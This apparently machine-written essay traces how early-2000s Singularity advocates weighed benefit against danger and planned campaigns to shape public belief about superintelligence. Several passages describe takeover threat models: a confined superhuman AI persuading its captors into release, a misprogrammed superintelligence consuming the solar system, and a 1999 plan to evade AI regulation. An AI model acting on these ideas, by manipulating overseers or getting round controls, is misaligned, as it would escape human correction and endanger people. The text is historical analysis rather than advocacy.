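# Promoting the Singularity as an idea: benefit, risk and the deliberate spread of belief

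## What the Singularity meant around 2000 and who was talking about it

The technological Singularity, or "the Singularity", is the hypothetical creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the drastic change that its proponents expect to follow. The idea circulated among science-fiction writers and computer scientists through the 1980s and 1990s. Around 2000, a small group of its supporters, most of whom met on internet mailing lists, began to argue that public beliefs about the Singularity would affect how it went. They concluded that they should choose which beliefs to spread, and called this work memetics. Such a campaign could make a good outcome more likely, discredit the idea or hasten a bad outcome, depending partly on what they were promoting and how many people they could reach.

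### Vinge's essay

Most of this circle knew the idea in the form that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March and opened with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

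Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up together with its users. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on its steady improvement over the previous decades.

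Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be so large. Animals solve new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and it could also speed up the making of even better minds. On this last point Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

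Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. But if the Singularity was possible at all, he thought, it would come, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country banning it merely lets someone else get there first. He then qualified this fatalism by comparing the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. People still "have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote, though it may not be clear what the right nudge is. This is the essay's important passage for persuasion, because if people can't stop the Singularity but can influence how it starts, they have a reason to care what its first builders and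 their public believe.

He also expected the idea to become commonplace as the event drew near. He recalled that in the mid-1960s a radical idea took decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months.

### Competing definitions

By 2002 the word had picked up enough meanings for the philosopher Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, to sort them. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.) More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, published an exchange in which More separated three definitions:

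- **Prediction horizon.** The Singularity is the time beyond which people can no longer say anything useful about the future. Some writers put it at a fixed date, often around 2035. More pointed out that it need not have one, because the horizon moves forward as the observer does.
- **Runaway AI.** Superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and leaves humans behind, with no guaranteed place for them. More associated this version with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In its happier variants the AIs raise humans to their own level by "uploading" them, that is, by copying their minds into computers.
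- **Surge.** Humanity passes quickly but continuously into a "posthuman" condition of agelessness and much greater intelligence. Different people may be at different stages at the same time, and long life may well come before superintelligence.

More expected the surge, probably around the middle of the century, but did not think it inevitable. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author whose website carried the exchange, also preferred the surge, but he was more optimistic and thought technological progress was essentially impossible to halt.

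One of these claims can be true while another is false. Fifty years of longer lives and brain implants would be a surge without runaway AI. A runaway AI whose goals its builders had chosen and understood would be partly predictable, so it would not meet the prediction-horizon definition. Evidence for one claim also does not carry over to another. A chart of rising computer power gives some support to a surge but is little help in judging whether a human-level AI would become vastly superhuman within days. The claims differ most in the practical advice they lead to. Someone who takes the prediction horizon strictly has no way to plan for what lies past it, while someone who expects runaway AI will think the design of the first such system matters most.

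Individual promoters were not consistent in how they described the Singularity. The press release for Kurzweil's website, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), quotes him in February of that year describing technological change so fast that it "represents a rupture in the fabric of human history". A month later Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, called it a merger between human and machine intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the main author of the strategy of deliberately spreading beliefs, wanted a narrower definition. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, complained that the talk of an abrupt "rupture" was vague and popular mainly with outsiders. That claim was too simple, since Kurzweil had used the word himself. Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the events that follow from the rise of greater-than-human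 intelligence in any form, which is close to Vinge's definition.

Two years earlier, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) had argued that the differences should not matter much in practice. A person expecting only enormous economic growth, he reasoned, should divide their efforts in about the same way as a person expecting the planet's mass to become computers. This works if every version of the event is good and the only task is to bring it sooner, but it fails if one version might kill everybody, because it may then make more sense to work on delay or safety.

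### The groups

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. More and a fellow graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* by the sociologist James Hughes (2002). Members wanted longer lives, greater intelligence, settlement in space and, mostly, much less government. Hughes cites a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80% of extropians were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017.

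They were few. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. Five years later the list had 328 subscribers, according to the subject line of Leitl (2000), *Re: META: 328 subscribers*. Hughes's statement that the extropian lists attracted thousands of subscribers over a decade fits these numbers if many people joined and left. The list could still attract prominent people. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, including Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge then joined an open debate on the Extropians list for two weeks.

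Yudkowsky thought the Extropians talked too much about the remote future. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he announced a restricted list for people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and joked that he would relax the entry standards for any random millionaire. He barred debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle. He also barred philosophy and ethics, except that members could cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or mention philosophical and moral principles as "good things to popularize". Persuasion was on the agenda a year before the Singularity Institute existed, as Yudkowsky hoped that researchers and popularisers would teach each other how to present accurate information to the public.

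The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates two further ventures to 2000. The first message on the SL4 mailing list went out on 6 February. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how radical a technology a reader can contemplate comfortably. The list was meant for advanced topics rather than repeating the basics, and its chat room usually held a dozen people or more, according to the SL4 website. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed on 27 July. This nonprofit set out to build a self-improving AI and later turned to AI safety under the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By April 2001, people on SL4 were discussing how the public would react to the Singularity and how the Institute should handle the media, according to a subscriber writing as Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal*.

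The Foresight Institute was better connected. Its chairman was Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule), and it held regular meetings for its supporters in Silicon Valley. Foresight's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), the announcement for its May 2000 meeting, advertised 200 participants and the theme "Confronting Singularity". Foresight (2000) published photographs of attendees, including Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson.

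Only Kurzweil had a mass audience. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had reached number one among Amazon's science books, and in February 2001 he launched KurzweilAI.net for the "educated lay public". *Top KurzweilAI.net News of 2001* (2002) lists the editors' picks from the 724 stories the site ran in its first year.

These numbers can't be added together because they include many of the same people. For example, Angelica (2002) reported in *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky each led a discussion of the Singularity at a Foresight gathering in April 2002. The figures suggest an active core numbering in the hundreds, including one bestselling author whose account of the Singularity differed somewhat from the others'.

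### Memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a slogan or a belief, that copies itself between minds somewhat as genes copy themselves between bodies. Memes that people pass on more often become more common, whether or not they are true or good for the people who carry them. Extropians knew the theory well, and *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists Dawkins's book among ten that cover the basics of their thought. Anders Sandberg, the founder of a Swedish transhumanist group, applied the theory to the movement itself in 1994. In a passage that Hughes quotes, he attributed extropianism's success to the meme having organised its "hosts" better than rival transhumanist memes had.

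Programmers could easily treat this as an engineering problem. If an idea spreads because of its own features, changing those features can change how it spreads, much as editing code changes what a program does. Foresight took this view in its 2000 invitation. It proposed to influence the outcome of the Singularity "by influencing initial conditions", which is almost Vinge's own wording. Its tools would be memes, which it described as infectious ideas "which we create and launch, with excellent success to date". Attendees would work on new memes and on open-source programs for polishing and distributing them.

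They used the same vocabulary to discuss losing control of an idea. Max More worried that a "memeset" of sudden salvation, the religious Rapture in technological form, would hijack the Singularity, especially if people thought it would arrive on a particular date through other people's work. Kurzweil replied that the reverse might have happened, with irrational belief systems hijacking what had always been a longing for the Singularity.

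Memetics never became a science that could guide such engineering. Bruce Edmonds, a British researcher in social simulation, argued in the field's own *Journal of Memetics* in 2005 that the analogy with genes had added no power to explain or predict beyond what people who study culture already had. Foresight and Yudkowsky therefore had no theory they could use to predict which version of an idea would spread, or what people would do once they held it. The strategy could still work, since advertisers and political campaigners influence belief without such a theory. But the promoters had to rely on the same rules of thumb as campaigners, and talk of designing and launching memes suggested more control than they had.

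### Singularitarians

The meaning of "Singularitarian" changed in these years. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS; input please*, credited the word to the Extropian Mark Plus, who in 1991 had used it for anyone who believes the concept of a Singularity. In the Principles, which first appeared on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky redefined it as a person who thinks it desirable to create smarter-than-human intelligence through technology "and who works to that end". He explicitly changed the meaning of "-arian" from a believer to an active advocate, and of "Singularity" from the meme to the event.

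He treated activism as a matter of degree. He rated helping when a chance comes along at 25%, looking for chances at 50%, and planning and creating them at 80%. For someone to count as a Singularitarian, the Singularity they expect must also be a natural event that people bring about with technology; he thought those who expect Armageddon should call it that. It must also happen to humanity as a whole, so he excluded anyone working for a Singularity in order to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind.

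Other writers did not keep to Yudkowsky's definition of "Singularitarian". By 2002, More was writing about "Passive Singularitarians", a contradiction in terms under that definition. Kurzweil later titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" without adopting Yudkowsky's specific principles. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, some writers now apply the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity.

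Yudkowsky had expected this. He said he was strict about religion because "if we go public we're going to get a lot of loonies", and strict about private Singularities because of the risk that critics would call the movement Nazis, and be right. "I'm just trying to keep the word - and the meme - clean", he wrote. He listed shaping Singularitarians "by shaping the meme" among the purposes of the Principles. Although he had moved the definition away from the meme and towards the event, he still thought the event's supporters had to manage the meme. He set out how they might do this in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to the mailing lists on the same day.

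## Benefit, danger or both: how the framing changed from 1993 to 2013

Around 2000, journalists often reduced the Singularity and its related technologies to a choice between good news and a warning. Dixon (2000) offered readers the alternatives "Star Trek or Terminator?" in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article published that October.

This treats two questions as one: whether the Singularity would be good or bad, and whether anyone can influence it. The answer to the second determines what an audience should do. Campaigning against a danger makes sense if a treaty could avert it, but there is little point if nobody can. Likewise, a benefit needs a great many supporters if people could lose it by acting too late, but none if it will arrive regardless.

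Influencing the Singularity could mean preventing it or changing when it happens, which dangerous technology arrives first, or what goals the first superhuman mind has. Most writers in this debate thought prevention was hopeless and disagreed about the other three.

### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

In the abstract of his 1993 NASA paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked separately whether people could avoid progress towards the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. He answered no to the first question and perhaps to the second.

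Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". He thought humans might go extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening possibility. Superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, and these lesser minds might be the closest thing to humans left. Some might only process signals. Others might resemble people, but be so devoted to one task that a person like them in the 1990s would have been put in a mental hospital.

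He also expected the two obvious methods of control to fail: locking the machine up, and building in rules like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He compared a confined machine to a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He still found the idea of obedient superhuman servants wonderful, and imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods".

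People might still affect how the Singularity came about. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks would probably be easier than building an AI from scratch. He suggested modest projects, such as chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and better software for group work.

Bill Joy was much surer that the future was dangerous and that people could change it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the April cover story of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described how people might come to depend on machines so much that turning them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered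 Kaczynski criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage and began showing it to friends to see how they reacted.

Joy based his argument on self-replication. A robot, an engineered organism or a nanotechnological device might copy itself and get out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and protected information, but he thought individuals or small groups could use the new technologies with knowledge alone. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and thought a robot species would be a small step from there. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. He also cited Kurzweil, the best-known optimist in the debate, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which could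 also mean a risk above 30%.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not think it was too late. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme. Joy also admitted that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to check businesses on a scale that no treaty had attempted, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

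The essay got attention at once. On 17 March, the technology news site The Register (2000) called it a landmark and "scary stuff", and complained that sensationalists, or perhaps rivals of Joy's employer, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation.

In October, Kurzweil (2000) replied with *Promise and Peril*, which accepted most of Joy's premises. He said he shared Joy's concerns, had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, so there is no single project to cancel. In his view, a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody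 would develop their treatments.

He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything able to replicate itself in the natural environment, or could design devices that must fetch their replication instructions from a secure central server. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that these viruses are rarely lethal, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that was. The comparison is flawed because defences against computer viruses improved as people survived each attack and learned from it, which would be impossible after an attack that killed everyone.

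In the same article, Kurzweil asked who could say that machines more intelligent than humans would remain "reliably friendly". His safeguards were mainly for self-replicating devices and organisms, and he did not answer his question about AI. In March 2001, he told people who preferred to stay biological that machine intelligence would seem to them like "transcendent servants", friendly and attentive to all their needs, but he did not explain why the machines would behave this way.

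By then Kurzweil had also moved closer to presenting intelligent machines as inevitable. He compared ethical debates to "stones in a stream" that the water runs around. He argued that the machines would come from thousands of small, sensible steps by companies that had to keep improving their products or go out of business. He pointed out that Sun Microsystems was not going to stop making more powerful computers because of its own chief scientist's fears. He had ended the earlier article by saying that the story of the century "has not yet been written". The two positions are compatible if people can affect how safely the machines arrive but not whether they do. But someone who heard only that their arrival was inevitable would have little reason to work on safety, and in 2002 Yudkowsky objected to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity partly on such grounds.

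### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

Yudkowsky was as frightened of nanotechnology as Joy was, but drew the opposite conclusion. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which also contained his scheme for spreading the idea, named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", he wrote. He defined success as the existence of at least one being with greater-than-human intelligence and enough power to prevent catastrophe. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, though he wrote that a war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

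He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 preferable. He presented these dates as his estimate of the deadline for getting AI before "other, more destructive technologies", not as forecasts. Progress might be slower, but he didn't think anyone could count on having until 2020. To go fast enough, he wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software and a commercial industry to grow around it. He also wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project might move to Australia or even China.

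The Principles gave a longer defence of speed. Yudkowsky argued that sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He thought a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. Delay would not change the choice, and people would die of old age in the meantime. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive. Enforcing a delay would also require coercion, which he argued would push the work into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.

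He applied this last argument even to nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short, planet-wide war. He opposed banning or regulating it, and compared steering the future by suppression to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He thought a ban would only hand the technology to outlaws, and that politicians who learned to regulate nanotechnology would regulate AI next. He also thought that if believers in each technology tried to suppress the others, they would spend their time sabotaging one another, and that nanotechnology might be needed for the computers that would run the AI.

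Yudkowsky thought the most common kind of scenario in which humanity misses out on utopia was one where superintelligences have "no particular reason to be fond of humanity" and break people up for spare atoms. But he did not treat this as a reason to slow down. He suggested that perhaps the superintelligences would be right, and people who understood the issues well enough would agree and commit suicide. He also discussed a "Shiva-Singularity", in which everybody knows for certain that any superintelligence will exterminate humanity. He wrote that even this "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

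The Principles survive in a revision of 19 April 2001, so some of this wording may be later than January 2000. Yudkowsky had clearly changed part of the document. He wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. He added that matters had become more complicated with "the invention of Friendly AI".

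Rough arithmetic shows why this change mattered. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year. If the Singularity would end death, about 0.9% of the six billion people alive in 2000 would die because of a year's delay. Someone who counts only those people should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. Suppose each year of waiting also adds a 1% chance that a nanotechnological war kills everyone first. The delay then has to lower the chance of extinction from AI by about 1.9 points. For someone who also cares about all future generations, the deaths from a year's delay are negligible compared with extinction, so the threshold falls to about one point.

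If a superintelligence will be ethical because it is intelligent, or will reach its own conclusions about morality whatever its builders do, waiting gains nothing, because people can do nothing beforehand to make it safer. But if the builders' design determines whether an AI is friendly, an extra year to work on the design may well do more good than the delay does harm. Yudkowsky could therefore move from haste to caution by changing his mind only about where an AI's goals come from, while keeping his views on nanotechnology, death and the value of the future.

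### Bostrom and Goertzel

In *Existential Risks* (2002), first presented at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger from AI and also made the case for speed. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25%. He listed causes of sudden extinction roughly from most to least probable, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth.

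In his example of bad programming, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. Without malice, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mistake is making a subgoal the machine's highest goal. He also considered a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals without causing extinction, leaving a future with only a small fraction of the value it could have had.

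Bostrom doubted that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would work, because with something like a self-replicating device, a single breach might be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies develop and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called "differential technological development". Yudkowsky's rule against suppression allowed only the speeding up of protective technologies.

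Bostrom then argued that it was desirable to develop superintelligence early, because humanity will have to face its dangers at some point. If superintelligence comes before nanotechnology, it can help build defences against nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which humanity is vulnerable. Nanotechnology does little to make superintelligence safer, so humanity faces both dangers at nearly full strength if nanotechnology comes first. The main exception he allowed was for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

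The argument is sound if the danger from superintelligence is about the same whenever it arrives. Bostrom wrote as if it were, but in his own example the danger comes from programming mistakes, and researchers may make fewer of those after another twenty years of work. In that case, it could be better to delay superintelligence, even if it should still come before nanotechnology.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, was less certain than the others that people could influence the outcome. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) used "Transcension" for any fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, whether fast or slow. He described three possibilities. There may be many different futures beyond the Transcension, depending on present choices. Everything may settle into the same final state whatever people do. Or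 humanity may join other minds that got there long ago, and how it arrives will make no difference. He had "no idea" how probable each was. Working for a particular kind of Transcension makes sense only in the first case, since in the other two people have to decide only whether to seek one or avoid it.

In that case, Goertzel saw two main options. An "AI Buddha" would improve itself without limit, guided by a principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice. An "AI Big Brother" would be somewhat smarter than people, would not improve itself, and would use mass surveillance to stop anyone from building dangerous technology. He preferred the first but thought the second might prove wiser. To find out, he proposed research on AIs below the human level. A programme to educate the public would follow, and then a decision. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted the research done fairly fast because he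 feared what people would do with nanotechnology and genetic engineering.

He disagreed with Yudkowsky about which values to give an AI. He doubted that anything as messy as human moral intuition would survive as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and he expected abstract principles to last better. He thought experiments with simple self-modifying programs could test this only up to a point, because the Transcension would by its nature make earlier expectations obsolete. He also valued human survival less than Yudkowsky did. He had a "very strong personal bias" in favour of humanity but did not know whether its survival was best in a general sense.

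Goertzel was unusually open about the problem this created for persuasion. The more people accept a Transcension, the better its chances, and most people would find it easier to accept if they could be sure of carrying on with life on Earth as before. He did not think anyone could honestly promise them that. Advocates could lie about it, go ahead against most people's will, or try to convince people that the risk was acceptable, which was the option he chose. He thought Kurzweil, by contrast, played down how radical the change would be and was keen not to frighten ordinary people. Even so, Goertzel hoped his educational programme would teach a conclusion he had already reached, that "the rewards are worth the risks". An honest programme would have to allow for the possibility that people would learn the facts and disagree.

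| Author | Good or bad? | What can people influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Could be wonderful, or worse than extinction | Perhaps how it starts, but not whether it comes |
| Joy, 2000 | Grave danger | Whether to develop the most dangerous technologies at all |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Humanity's best hope, though it might kill everyone | The date, and so whether AI or nanotechnology comes first |
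| Kurzweil, 2000–2001 | Mostly good, with real dangers | Safeguards along the way, but not the arrival |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Either | The order of technologies and the goals of the first superintelligence |
| Goertzel, 2004 | Either | Unknown; possibly what kind of future follows |

Every author in the table thought the Singularity might end in catastrophe, but only Joy concluded that people should stop. Yudkowsky and Bostrom saw danger as a reason to want superintelligence soon. People who knew only that experts were worried could not have told whether those experts wanted AI research to go faster or slower.

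### The Institute turns from speed to safety

The Singularity Institute originally stated on its website that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". It argued on the same page that a Singularity effort with a strong vision might bring the transition forward by a few years and save millions of lives. This made the argument from daily deaths in the Principles part of the Institute's stated mission.

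The Institute's founding in July 2000 did not change this. Yudkowsky later added a notice to the Plan warning that much of it was obsolete. He no longer expected to need an AI industry or open-source volunteers, because he thought a private team might build a self-improving AI with fewer resources than he had believed. The notice changed the method but kept the deadline, and if anything it made AI sound closer.

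By April 2001, the Principles included Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals remain good for humanity. He now wrote that under a Friendly AI version of the Singularity, an enormously powerful mind "might still respect the choices" of all humans, but he kept the passages about going as fast as possible. Friendly AI began as an addition to the case for speed, because a group that knows how to build a safe AI has an extra reason to finish before groups that do not.

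By 2004, some less promotional text from the Institute was also in circulation. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from April, reproduced an introduction that appears to be the Institute's own. It compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down, and the part the blogger copied gave no hint of whether the event would be good or bad. Also in 2004, Goertzel described Yudkowsky as giving priority to making AI friendly because he thought it might go from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes.

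Outsiders found the combination puzzling. A commenter on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a notice for a 2006 conference, had thought most of the Institute's members were enthusiastic about the Singularity, but was now hearing that they dreaded it. The commenter understood the reply that a careful group should try to get there before a careless one, but asked, if disaster was the likelier result, "why hasten its arrival?" At best, the commenter thought, it was unclear whether hurrying or waiting was safer. The objection is fair, because racing to be first helps only if the careful group is likely to win, is likely to make its AI safe, and does not speed up everyone else.

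LittleSis, an online database of organisations and their backers, dates the Institute's focus on risk to 2005. Risk may have become its main concern around then, but its interest in safe design was at least four years older. By 2011, its official mission no longer included bringing the Singularity forward. In its strategic plan of that year, the Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". It listed safety first among its values and compared this to the extra safety measures that engineers build into bridges.

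In January 2013 the organisation also dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On his personal website, Yudkowsky wrote that the term had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He said the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky, who had tried to keep the word "clean" in 2000, advised readers to "forget the word" and think about what happens when technology produces minds smarter than humans. The passage uses the Institute's new name, so its present wording dates from 2013 or later.

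### Old pages and a word with two meanings

In the early 2010s, a prospective donor found the old mission statement still on the Institute's website and complained on a forum popular with the Institute's supporters. The donor had come to the Institute because of the risks from AI and was surprised to read that it wanted to accelerate the Singularity. When the donor wrote to ask, the Institute replied that the sentence was out of date and did not reflect its position. The donor pointed out that other visitors would not know this, and that potential donors are often looking for a reason not to give. The donor added that an organisation that hoped to shape the future of humanity ought to be able to keep its website up to date. A staff member agreed that parts of the site were out of date and asked for corrections, and the donor later volunteered to help.

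One participant in the discussion defended the page, arguing that when the Institute wrote it, "Singularity" simply meant "positive Singularity", so accelerating it meant accelerating something good. The participant said the Institute had since made people so aware of a negative Singularity that they now thought the word could mean either. The participant found it ironic that the Institute had made its own website obsolete through its "memetic influence", but did not see this as a sign of incompetence.

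If true, this would be the strategy's clearest success, since a tiny organisation would have changed what a word meant to the public. Two replies in the thread cast doubt on it. The first was that the rest of the page, with its promise to save millions by arriving a few years earlier, really did read like an argument for rushing. The second was that other people had raised the alarm before the Institute did. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, had predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, and Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had warned that robots might take over. Science-fiction writers had been writing about machines gone wrong for much longer.

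The second reply shows that the fear of machines was old, but not that people associated it with the word "Singularity". Vinge's 1993 essay is better evidence of that association, because it used the word and warned of extinction. The word was therefore linked to both benefit and danger seven years before the Institute existed. Joy drew his fears from Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and Kaczynski, and published them in a national magazine three months before the Institute was founded.

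The defender was right about a smaller group, the Singularitarians. For them the word was positive almost by definition, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues later taught them to ask what kind of Singularity they were working for. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may also have influenced a few important outsiders. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's first funders, for comments on his 2002 paper, though he also thanked Joy. There is little evidence for the claim about the wider public, because nobody in the thread offered a count of how people used the word before and after.

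The Institute's difficulty in taking back its own earlier message is much better documented. It had a new approach to AI by 2001 and a new official mission by 2011, but visitors to its own website could still read the old mission, and it had no control over copies elsewhere. Yudkowsky has since written that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers both the Plan and the Principles. A public archive of old text files still carries both, including the 2010 deadline and the Shiva-Singularity, without his later judgement.

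In 2000 the promoters were about to teach newcomers that faster progress toward the Singularity was safer, but within a few years their leading theorist no longer believed it. This is a problem for any plan to shape the future by reaching people first, because such a plan depends on early impressions lasting, and mistaken impressions last too.

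## The argument for spreading beliefs on purpose

*The Plan to Singularity* contains the fullest case for reaching people early. In *SITE*, his announcement of the document, Yudkowsky (2000) listed the length of every section. About 41 of the document's 403 kilobytes covered memetics, and most of the rest dealt with software, fundraising and nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky had been thinking about persuasion since at least December 1996, when another member of the Extropians list remarked that "memetic engineering" looked much the same as sales. He replied that it was almost the same, except that a memetic engineer designs the content of an idea as well as its presentation, and wants people to remember the idea and pass it on.

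### The premises

Yudkowsky did not set out the Plan's argument formally, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Singularity is more likely to succeed if it has many supporters and meets little opposition.
2. The idea is so powerful that if Singularitarians do not spread it, someone else will.
3. Hostile versions of the idea will certainly appear and spread.
4. Promoters can choose what people hear, and which people hear it, only in the early stages, so whoever arrives first does most to shape the reaction.
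5. Singularitarians should therefore plant friendly versions early.

The claim about whoever arrives first slightly overstates what he wrote. He listed four ways to deal with hostile ideas, and spreading positive ones first was only one of them. Promoters could also prepare rebuttals and get them out before the attacks, invent positive ideas that spread faster than the hostile ones, or "corrupt" the hostile ideas so that they did not lead to active opposition. He did not explain how to corrupt an idea, but it would presumably mean spoiling other people's arguments whether or not they were sound.

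The argument also does not specify who should hear the friendly version. Telling everybody would bring in supporters, but it would also alert opponents. Yudkowsky dealt with this by dividing the public into audiences and addressing them in order.

### Audiences, stages and money

Yudkowsky wanted internet millionaires and programmers to hear the whole idea, including the call to work for it. Other people who liked technology, from science-fiction fans to readers of *Wired*, would get what he called "Singularity-ownership memes", apparently ideas that would make them feel the Singularity was theirs. He also listed people whose reactions worried him, including chief executives, Greenpeace, politicians, television evangelists, journalists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs.

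He described the easiest and safest path as one with rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in self-improving AI, and executives who were happy to use AI in their businesses. The companies that rented out supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. Politicians would not interfere, television would ignore the subject, and the "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else.

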